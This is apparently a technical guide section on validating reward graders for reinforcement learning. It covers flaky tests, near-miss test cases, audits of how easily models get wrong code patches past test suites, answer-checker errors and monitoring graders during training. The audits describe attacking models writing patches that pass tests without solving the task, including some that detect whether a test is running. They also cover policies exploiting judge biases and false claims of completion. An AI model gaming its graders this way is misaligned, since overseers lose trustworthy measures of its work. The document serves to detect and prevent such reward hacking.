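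The number of tests in a suite has a similar effect. If each test fails independently once in 1,000 runs, a reference solution with 10 tests passes all three runs of a filter 97% of the time. One with 500 tests does only 22% of the time. A filter that requires identical results therefore favors tasks with small test suites, even if the tests are equally reliable.

A hard task can also pass the filter only because the policy always fails it, which hides an unstable test. Quarantine decisions therefore need rechecking during training, both for tasks that passed and for tasks that were quarantined.

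A team can see what a filter has removed by comparing the dropped and remaining tasks by subject, number of tests, running time and the policy's success rate. Repairs should start with the kind of task that the filter dropped at the highest rate. If repair is impossible, the team can add stable tasks of the same kind. Sampling the remaining tasks of that kind more often is easier, but it repeats a narrower set of problems.

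### Decision table

The cut-offs below follow from the calculations in this section, and no training experiment has tested them. Disagreement rates refer to the trajectories the current policy produces on the task.

| Cause | Disagreement rate | Policy's success rate | First choice | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault in a test, sandbox or rubric | Any | Any | Repair and re-grade | Quarantine |
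| Infrastructure fails before the policy starts | – | Any | New attempt without a score | Repair the infrastructure |
| Infrastructure fails during grading | – | Any | Repeat the grading | Score 0 if only this trajectory keeps failing |
| Random flips, cause unknown | Up to 5% | 20–80% | Accept, or vote if an attempt costs more than about 12 gradings | Majority of three |
| Random flips, cause unknown | Up to 20% | Below 20% | Confirm passes, or take a majority of three | Quarantine |
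| Random flips, cause unknown | 5–20% | 20–80% | Majority of three | Majority of five |
| Random flips, cause unknown | Up to 20% | Above 80% | Majority of three, or retry fails if false passes are rare | Majority of five |
| Random flips, cause unknown | Above 40% | Any | Search again for the cause | Quarantine |
| Random flips with known rates that differ between tasks, or a strong KL penalty | Up to 20% | Any | Vote, then correct for the remaining error rates | Drop the noisiest tasks |
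| Flips that depend on length, style or another trait | Any | Any | Repair | Vote if the right verdict is clearly more common, otherwise quarantine |

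## Testing the grader with edge cases and near-misses before training

Re-grading the same work can't reveal persistent errors, which the grader makes every time. To find them, a team has to grade work whose correct verdict it already knows. The most useful examples are near-misses, which are trajectories with one small, deliberate error.

Edge-case and near-miss testing should wait until the grader's verdicts are stable. Suppose a grader has no test for null passwords but crashes in 30% of its gradings and returns a fail each time it crashes. A patch that doesn't handle null passwords then fails 30% of the time, and each failure looks as if the grader had detected the error. Grading the patch three times reduces the chance that it fails every time to 2.7%, but the team would have to repeat every test this way, and repairing the crash first takes less effort.

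### Nine cases with known verdicts

Nine cases suit almost any task. The examples come from the login task:

| Case | Expected verdict | Example | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The supplied patch | Broken environment or tests |
| A different correct solution | Pass | The check is in a shared validation module | Tests tied to one implementation |
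| Correct answer in an unusual form | Pass | A correct patch with Windows line endings | Strict parsing |
| Completion just inside the time limit | Pass | Tests that take 58 of the allowed 60 seconds | A limit that triggers early under load |
| Empty attempt | Fail | No changed files | Tests that succeed before any work |
| All requirements but one | Fail | Rejects empty passwords but accepts null values | A missing test |
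| A claim of completion with no work done | Fail | No changed files, but a final message that reports success | A grader that relies on the message |
| Output fitted to the visible tests | Fail | A patch that works only for the account in the tests | Too few inputs, or always the same ones |
| Right result with something else broken | Fail | Rejects empty passwords and some valid ones | No tests of existing behavior |

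The empty attempt and the false claim leave identical files and differ only in the final message. If the grader passes only the false claim, it is relying on the message. If it passes both, the tests probably succeed on the untouched repository.

The task's instructions determine whether an unusual form is correct. A grader may reject 2/4 if the prompt asks for a fraction in lowest terms. If the prompt doesn't specify a form, the team should either accept 2/4 or add the requirement to the prompt, so that the policy isn't penalized for breaking an unstated rule.

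Adding a pause to a correct solution is an easy way to produce the slow case. That case should run on the slowest machines and under the heaviest load that training will use. For graders that award partial credit, "fail" in the table means a clearly lower reward than the reference solution gets.

### Making near-misses

The policy's own trajectories are the best starting material, because their style, length and running time match what the grader will receive in training. The procedure is:

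1. Take a trajectory that passes consistently and that an independent check finds correct.
2. Make the smallest change that breaks one requirement.
3. Confirm without the grader that the changed version is wrong.
4. Grade the original and the changed version several times under the same conditions.
5. Do the reverse with a trajectory that fails: make the smallest change that corrects it, confirm that it is now correct, and grade both versions.

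Keeping the change small makes the result easy to interpret. If the grader passes the near-miss, its tests don't cover the requirement that the change broke. If the near-miss also contained a syntax error, a rejection wouldn't be evidence that the grader checks the requirement. The original is a control, because if it fails too, something other than the deliberate error is responsible.

A patch meant to be wrong may turn out to be right, so it needs independent confirmation. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the task. When the model could not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference fix except for trivial differences such as spacing. Counting those 28 as wrong would have made the tests look faulty for accepting correct work.

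Rajan's audit confirms errors in two stages. It first discards patches whose changed lines match the reference. For the rest, a model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice on the reference solution, and the audit drops any input whose result differs between the two runs. A patch counts as different if its result differs from the reference solution's on any remaining input.

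A result that differs from the reference's can still be correct, because the reference may do more than the task asks. The audit therefore records separately whether the difference appears on an input that the task description mentions. For a hand-made near-miss, the team should be able to name the sentence in the prompt that the change violates.

The script that applies the near-miss should stop if any part of the patch fails to apply. Rajan found that one of the audit's scripts had applied the parts that fit, dropped the rest and run the tests anyway. A near-miss could lose its deliberate error this way, and the grader would then be right to pass it.

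### The login task worked through

Suppose the original login function skips the password check when the password is empty or null. The policy fixes this by adding two lines at the top:

```python
def login(name, password):
    if not password:        # added by the policy
        return False        # added by the policy
    if password and hash_password(password) != stored_hash(name):
        return False
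    return True
```

The grader tests an empty password and a null value, both for an account called "ana". Older tests check that Ana can log in with "correct-password" but not with a wrong one. The patch passes all of these tests.

Each near-miss changes only the first added line. The independent check calls the function directly, using a second account, "ben", whose valid password is "tulip42". Suppose ten gradings of each version give these results:

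| First added line | Independent check | Expected | Passes in ten gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if not password:` | All calls behave correctly | Pass | 10 |
| `if password == "":` | Ana can log in with a null value | Fail | 0 |
| `if name == "ana" and not password:` | Ben can log in with an empty password | Fail | 10 |
| `if not password or len(password) < 8:` | Ben can't log in with his valid password | Fail | 10 |
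| `if not password or password.isspace():` | Unclear whether a password may consist of spaces | None yet | – |

The grader rejects the patch with the missing null check but passes two wrong patches every time, because the tests use only one account, which has a long password. The team can fix this by creating a new account with a random name and a short valid password for each grading, and running the password tests on it too. The last version isn't a near-miss until the prompt specifies whether a password may consist only of spaces, so the team should either add that rule or leave the case out.

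In the reverse direction, suppose another attempt moved the password code into a new file and handled empty passwords but not null values. The grader rightly fails it. Direct calls confirm that adding the null check makes it correct, but the grader still fails it ten times out of ten. The log shows that an old test replaces `hash_password` in the original file with a dummy version, which the moved code never calls. The test is too strict because the prompt doesn't say where the code must be. It should call the login function with a real account instead.

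After both repairs, the team grades the nine cases, the near-misses and the corrected attempt again.

### What forty rejections prove

Suppose the team makes 40 near-misses for a collection of tasks, and the graders reject all of them. The bound from the section on re-grading also applies here:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

A grader that rejects all 40 wrong attempts in a test could still have a rate of accepting wrong attempts of about 7%. If the policy solves 5% of its attempts and the grader passes every correct attempt and 7% of the wrong ones, 57% of the passed attempts are wrong.

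The bound covers only the kinds of error in the sample. If all 40 near-misses omit a null check, they provide no evidence about how the grader treats other errors. If they cover ten kinds of error with four examples each, the bound for any one kind is 53%. Ten near-misses from the same task also provide less evidence about the collection than one from each of ten tasks, because each task usually has its own tests. Near-misses also aren't a random sample of the policy's mistakes, so the 7% is not an upper bound on the FPR in training.

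Grading near-misses usually takes less time than confirming the errors. At the 21 seconds per grading that Ding and colleagues measured, grading 40 near-misses three times each takes 42 minutes in one container.

### How many wrong patches code graders accept

Rajan's audit measures how easily an attacker can get a wrong patch past a test suite. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. The attacking model reads the issue and the tests that a fix must pass, then proposes up to three patches per task. In the main setup, it also gets the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labeled as the solution it must avoid.

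| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so the acceptance rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader. A supplier who reports that an attack found nothing should also name the model, the information it had and the number of attempts. The last row is closest to training conditions, because a policy doesn't see the reference patch. The tasks come from only two software projects, so the percentages may not apply to other sets of tasks.

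Some of the accepted patches handled only the inputs in the tests, some checked whether a test was running, and others fixed the reported case but broke related behavior. The test set for a coding environment's grader should include near-misses of all three kinds.

An attack shows what a grader would accept, which may be much worse than what policies usually submit. Rajan also examined the released trajectories that trained the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests. Among 873 whose patches differed from the reference, 19.4% behaved differently on a case in the issue. A model review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, though the figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which of two reviews counts. The same method found 5.4% in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and a similar one found 2.3% in a third, Open-SWE-Traces. No person checked these judgments.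 These rates are shares of trajectories, while the attack rates are shares of tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

To test graders of scientific results with automated near-misses, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 tasks in 780 ways, for example by rescaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed outputs in which other required values were missing.

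Attacks by language models exposed none of these five faults, perhaps partly because an attacker looks for a shortcut to full reward, whereas a corrupted output tests one tolerance or field at a time. The test set should therefore include both attacks and corrupted outputs. Automated corruption needs no model, but even if the grader rejects all of about 20 corrupted outputs for a task, the upper bound on its acceptance rate for such outputs is still 14%.

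### Repair tests can be wrong too

A language model can write another test to close a gap, but that test may itself be wrong. In Rajan's audit, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that produced a verdict failed on the reference patch, which is the 61.9% mentioned in the section on remedies. The failures Rajan examined had ordinary causes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Running each new test on the reference solution catches all of these errors.

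A test can also accept the reference patch without catching the error it was written for. Rajan asked a model judge whether each new test would block a particular wrong patch, then ran the test on both the reference and the wrong patch. Of the 61 tests that the judge endorsed and that gave a conclusive result when run, 31 accepted the reference and rejected the wrong patch, 14 rejected the reference, and 16 accepted both.

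An early version of the audit relied on the judge and counted 9 of 11 tasks as repaired. Rajan checked the repairs by execution in two runs. In one, the judge had marked 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but only 1 was. In the other, which first discarded tests that failed on the reference, the judge had marked 5 as repaired and execution confirmed 2.

A new test should therefore pass the reference solution and at least one different correct solution, and fail the near-miss that prompted it. It is practical to require tests to pass the reference and fail the wrong patch on a larger scale, since Rajan produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

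### Correct answers in other forms

For answer checkers, software can generate the correct variants. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, for example by adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Because each rewrite is still correct, every rejection is a false negative, and nobody has to label the answers.

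Xin tested four widely used checkers this way. Each was scored only on the answer forms that it is meant to handle:

| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Main source of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No verdict on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
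| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

A period or line break after the answer was often enough to cause a rejection. This is much easier to fix than a misread formula. The two versions of Math-Verify differ only in their settings, yet they disagreed on half of the rewrites, so a team should test the exact configuration it will use in training.

The cascade made no errors when it returned a verdict, but it returned none for 12.7% of the rewrites. Xin counts missing verdicts separately from rejections because reducing rejections requires better comparison rules, while reducing missing verdicts requires software that doesn't crash on the input.

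The method also works with small changes that make a correct answer wrong. The cascade accepted some answers that were off by one because its numeric tolerance was one part in 10,000. It rejected every such answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The average acceptance rate was 16%, which hides this threshold. A test set with only small numbers would have missed the fault, so near-misses for numeric answers should cover every order of magnitude that the tasks use.

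Rewrites show which forms a checker rejects, but a team has to examine real rejections to learn how often a policy writes those forms. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most of them rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. It is therefore worth checking a sample of the policy's own rejected responses even when the nine cases give the expected verdicts.

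Model judges also need adversarial tests of their own, because some inputs with no useful content can make them return a pass.

### Auditing a whole collection

Making near-misses by hand for thousands of tasks is too slow, so a large collection needs a faster way to find its worst graders. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes one for Python exercises. Before training, the model writes 16 solutions per task. Each solution runs against about three original tests and about 105 additional ones. Of the solutions that pass the original tests, the share that fail the additional ones is the task's leakiness.

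This score predicted which tasks would give undeserved rewards in training. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false passes was 0.80, and it barely changed after controlling for difficulty. On tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false passes by this measure, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

A clean audit score was weak evidence that an individual task's grader was sound. Training attempts later exposed false passes on 74 tasks with clean scores. These tasks had a median of 14 solutions that passed the original tests, and finding no false passes among 14 solutions is still consistent with 19% of passes being false. The evidence is weaker for hard tasks, because few of their 16 solutions pass. The audit is good for deciding which graders to repair first, but a task with few passing solutions needs hand-made near-misses.

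The additional tests were also sometimes wrong. The study examined all 2,821 apparent false passes from one model's training, and its first set of rules classified 69% as real bugs. That figure fell to 48% after corrections for faulty tests, invalid inputs and similar problems. Someone therefore still has to check the apparent false passes that a stricter test suite finds.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for both tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept wrong ones. An automated filter checked the prompts, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents, which could access the code and run tests, then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken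 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

The faults fell into four classes, which correspond to different parts of the test set:

| Fault | Effect on training | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the prompt doesn't mention | False negatives | A different correct solution |
| The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | False negatives | A correct solution written from the prompt alone |
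| The tests cover too little of the task | False positives | Near-misses |
| The prompt contradicts the tests | Rewards for ignoring the prompt | A solution that follows the prompt literally |

The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review named it in only 4.1%. Missing tests are hard to find by reading, but a near-miss exposes them when the grader passes it. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the other 445.

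A high pass rate did not show that the tasks were sound. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark and failed about 144 tasks, but both reviews found more broken tasks than that. The agent-assisted review found 200. Even if all the tasks the model failed were among those 200, it still passed at least 56 broken ones.

Graders can still accept wrong answers after extensive repairs. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineering work repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. An attack on the new version using Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

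### Acceptance checks for shared environments

A team that downloads or buys an environment needs evidence that its grader works, but there is no common format for that evidence. OpenEnv, an open-source project for sharing training environments, has proposed automatic validation in a design document, RFC 008. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, the aim is to measure an environment's quality and how much it contributes to model learning.

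A model's improvement during training doesn't establish that its grader is correct. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the original and the additional tests led to final scores on held-out tasks that differed by only 0.2 points, so a check based on improvement alone would have rated them about equally.

For a shared environment, the most useful evidence is a set of stored trajectories that the recipient can grade again. The set should include the nine cases and the near-misses, the expected verdict for each and the reason for it, the number of gradings, and the versions of the grader and container image. The recipient can then repeat the gradings on its own machines and add near-misses the supplier has not seen. Unseen near-misses matter because a supplier can adjust a grader until it passes a known test set without fixing similar faults elsewhere.

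### Checking the grader during training

A grader that passes these tests may become less accurate during training, even if nobody changes it. As the policy improves, its wrong answers may become more convincing, and its correct answers may take forms that the test set didn't include. Gupta and Joshi collected several measurements of such shifts. The last row comes from a longer run in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*:

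| Grader | Measured shift | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge without a reference answer | Rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models, but only 17% from stronger ones | Comparison of models, no training |
| Majority vote among the policy's own answers | Accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps | Training |
| Weak model judge with medical rubrics | The share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% | Training |
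| Strong model judge with medical rubrics | No such trend | Training |
| Python tests with gaps | No growth in the share of false passes over 800 steps | Training |

The evidence is strongest for graders that have no trusted reference. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that answer checkers with a reference lose accuracy in the same way, and the Python tests are a counterexample at small scale. But those experiments used short programs and models of about a billion parameters, so they don't rule out a loss of accuracy on longer tasks or with stronger policies.

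The reward curve can't show whether a grader accepts wrong answers, because those answers earn the same reward as correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a training system ordinarily observes is generally not enough to detect these errors, so finding them takes separate information about correctness.

The fixed set of stored trajectories used to catch silent updates to a judge should also include the nine cases and the near-misses. Re-grading this set can't detect a new kind of wrong answer, because its trajectories never change. To detect one, the team needs fresh trajectories from the current policy and an independent check of whether they are correct, such as a longer test suite, a human review or a stronger judge whose accuracy the team has measured.

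Running the checks about every 50 training steps is a reasonable start. Gupta and Joshi report that policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases that researchers had planted in model judges. The checks should be more frequent if the policy updates unusually fast or the grader is a model judge.

The fresh sample should include passes and fails, because the share of passes that are false is easy to misread. Suppose a grader has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%. When the policy solves 20% of its attempts, about 18% of the passes are false. When it solves 60%, the same grader should produce only 4% false passes. If the share is still 18%, the FPR has risen to 30%. The following formula gives the rate directly:

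FPR = m · f / (m · f + (1 − m) · (1 − g))

Here m is the pass rate, f the share of checked passes that are false, and g the share of checked fails that are false.

The team should agree on a stopping rule before training starts. The thresholds here come from simple probability calculations, and no training experiment has tested them. Suppose the team checks 100 passes at the start and finds 5 false ones, then checks another 100 at each interval. It should pause training if any of the following happens:

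- A trajectory in the fixed set that always got the same verdict now gets a different one.
- The fresh sample contains 13 or more false passes. With an unchanged rate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.
- The estimated FPR has at least doubled, and a second sample confirms it.
- Several false passes use the same trick, whatever their total number, because the policy may be learning an error that leads to collapse.
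- The average reward has risen since the last check, while the independently measured success rate has fallen beyond its margin of error.

The threshold of 13 false passes reliably detects only large changes. If the share of false passes rises from 5% to 10%, a sample of 100 passes will reach the threshold only about one time in five. False alarms are also likely over repeated checks. If each check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one. When the count is the only warning, the team should check another 100 passes before changing anything.

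If the second sample confirms the problem, the team should stop the run, repair the grader and add the new false passes to the fixed set. They should then resume training from the last checkpoint before the errors increased, because a policy may keep using a trick after the grader has stopped rewarding it.
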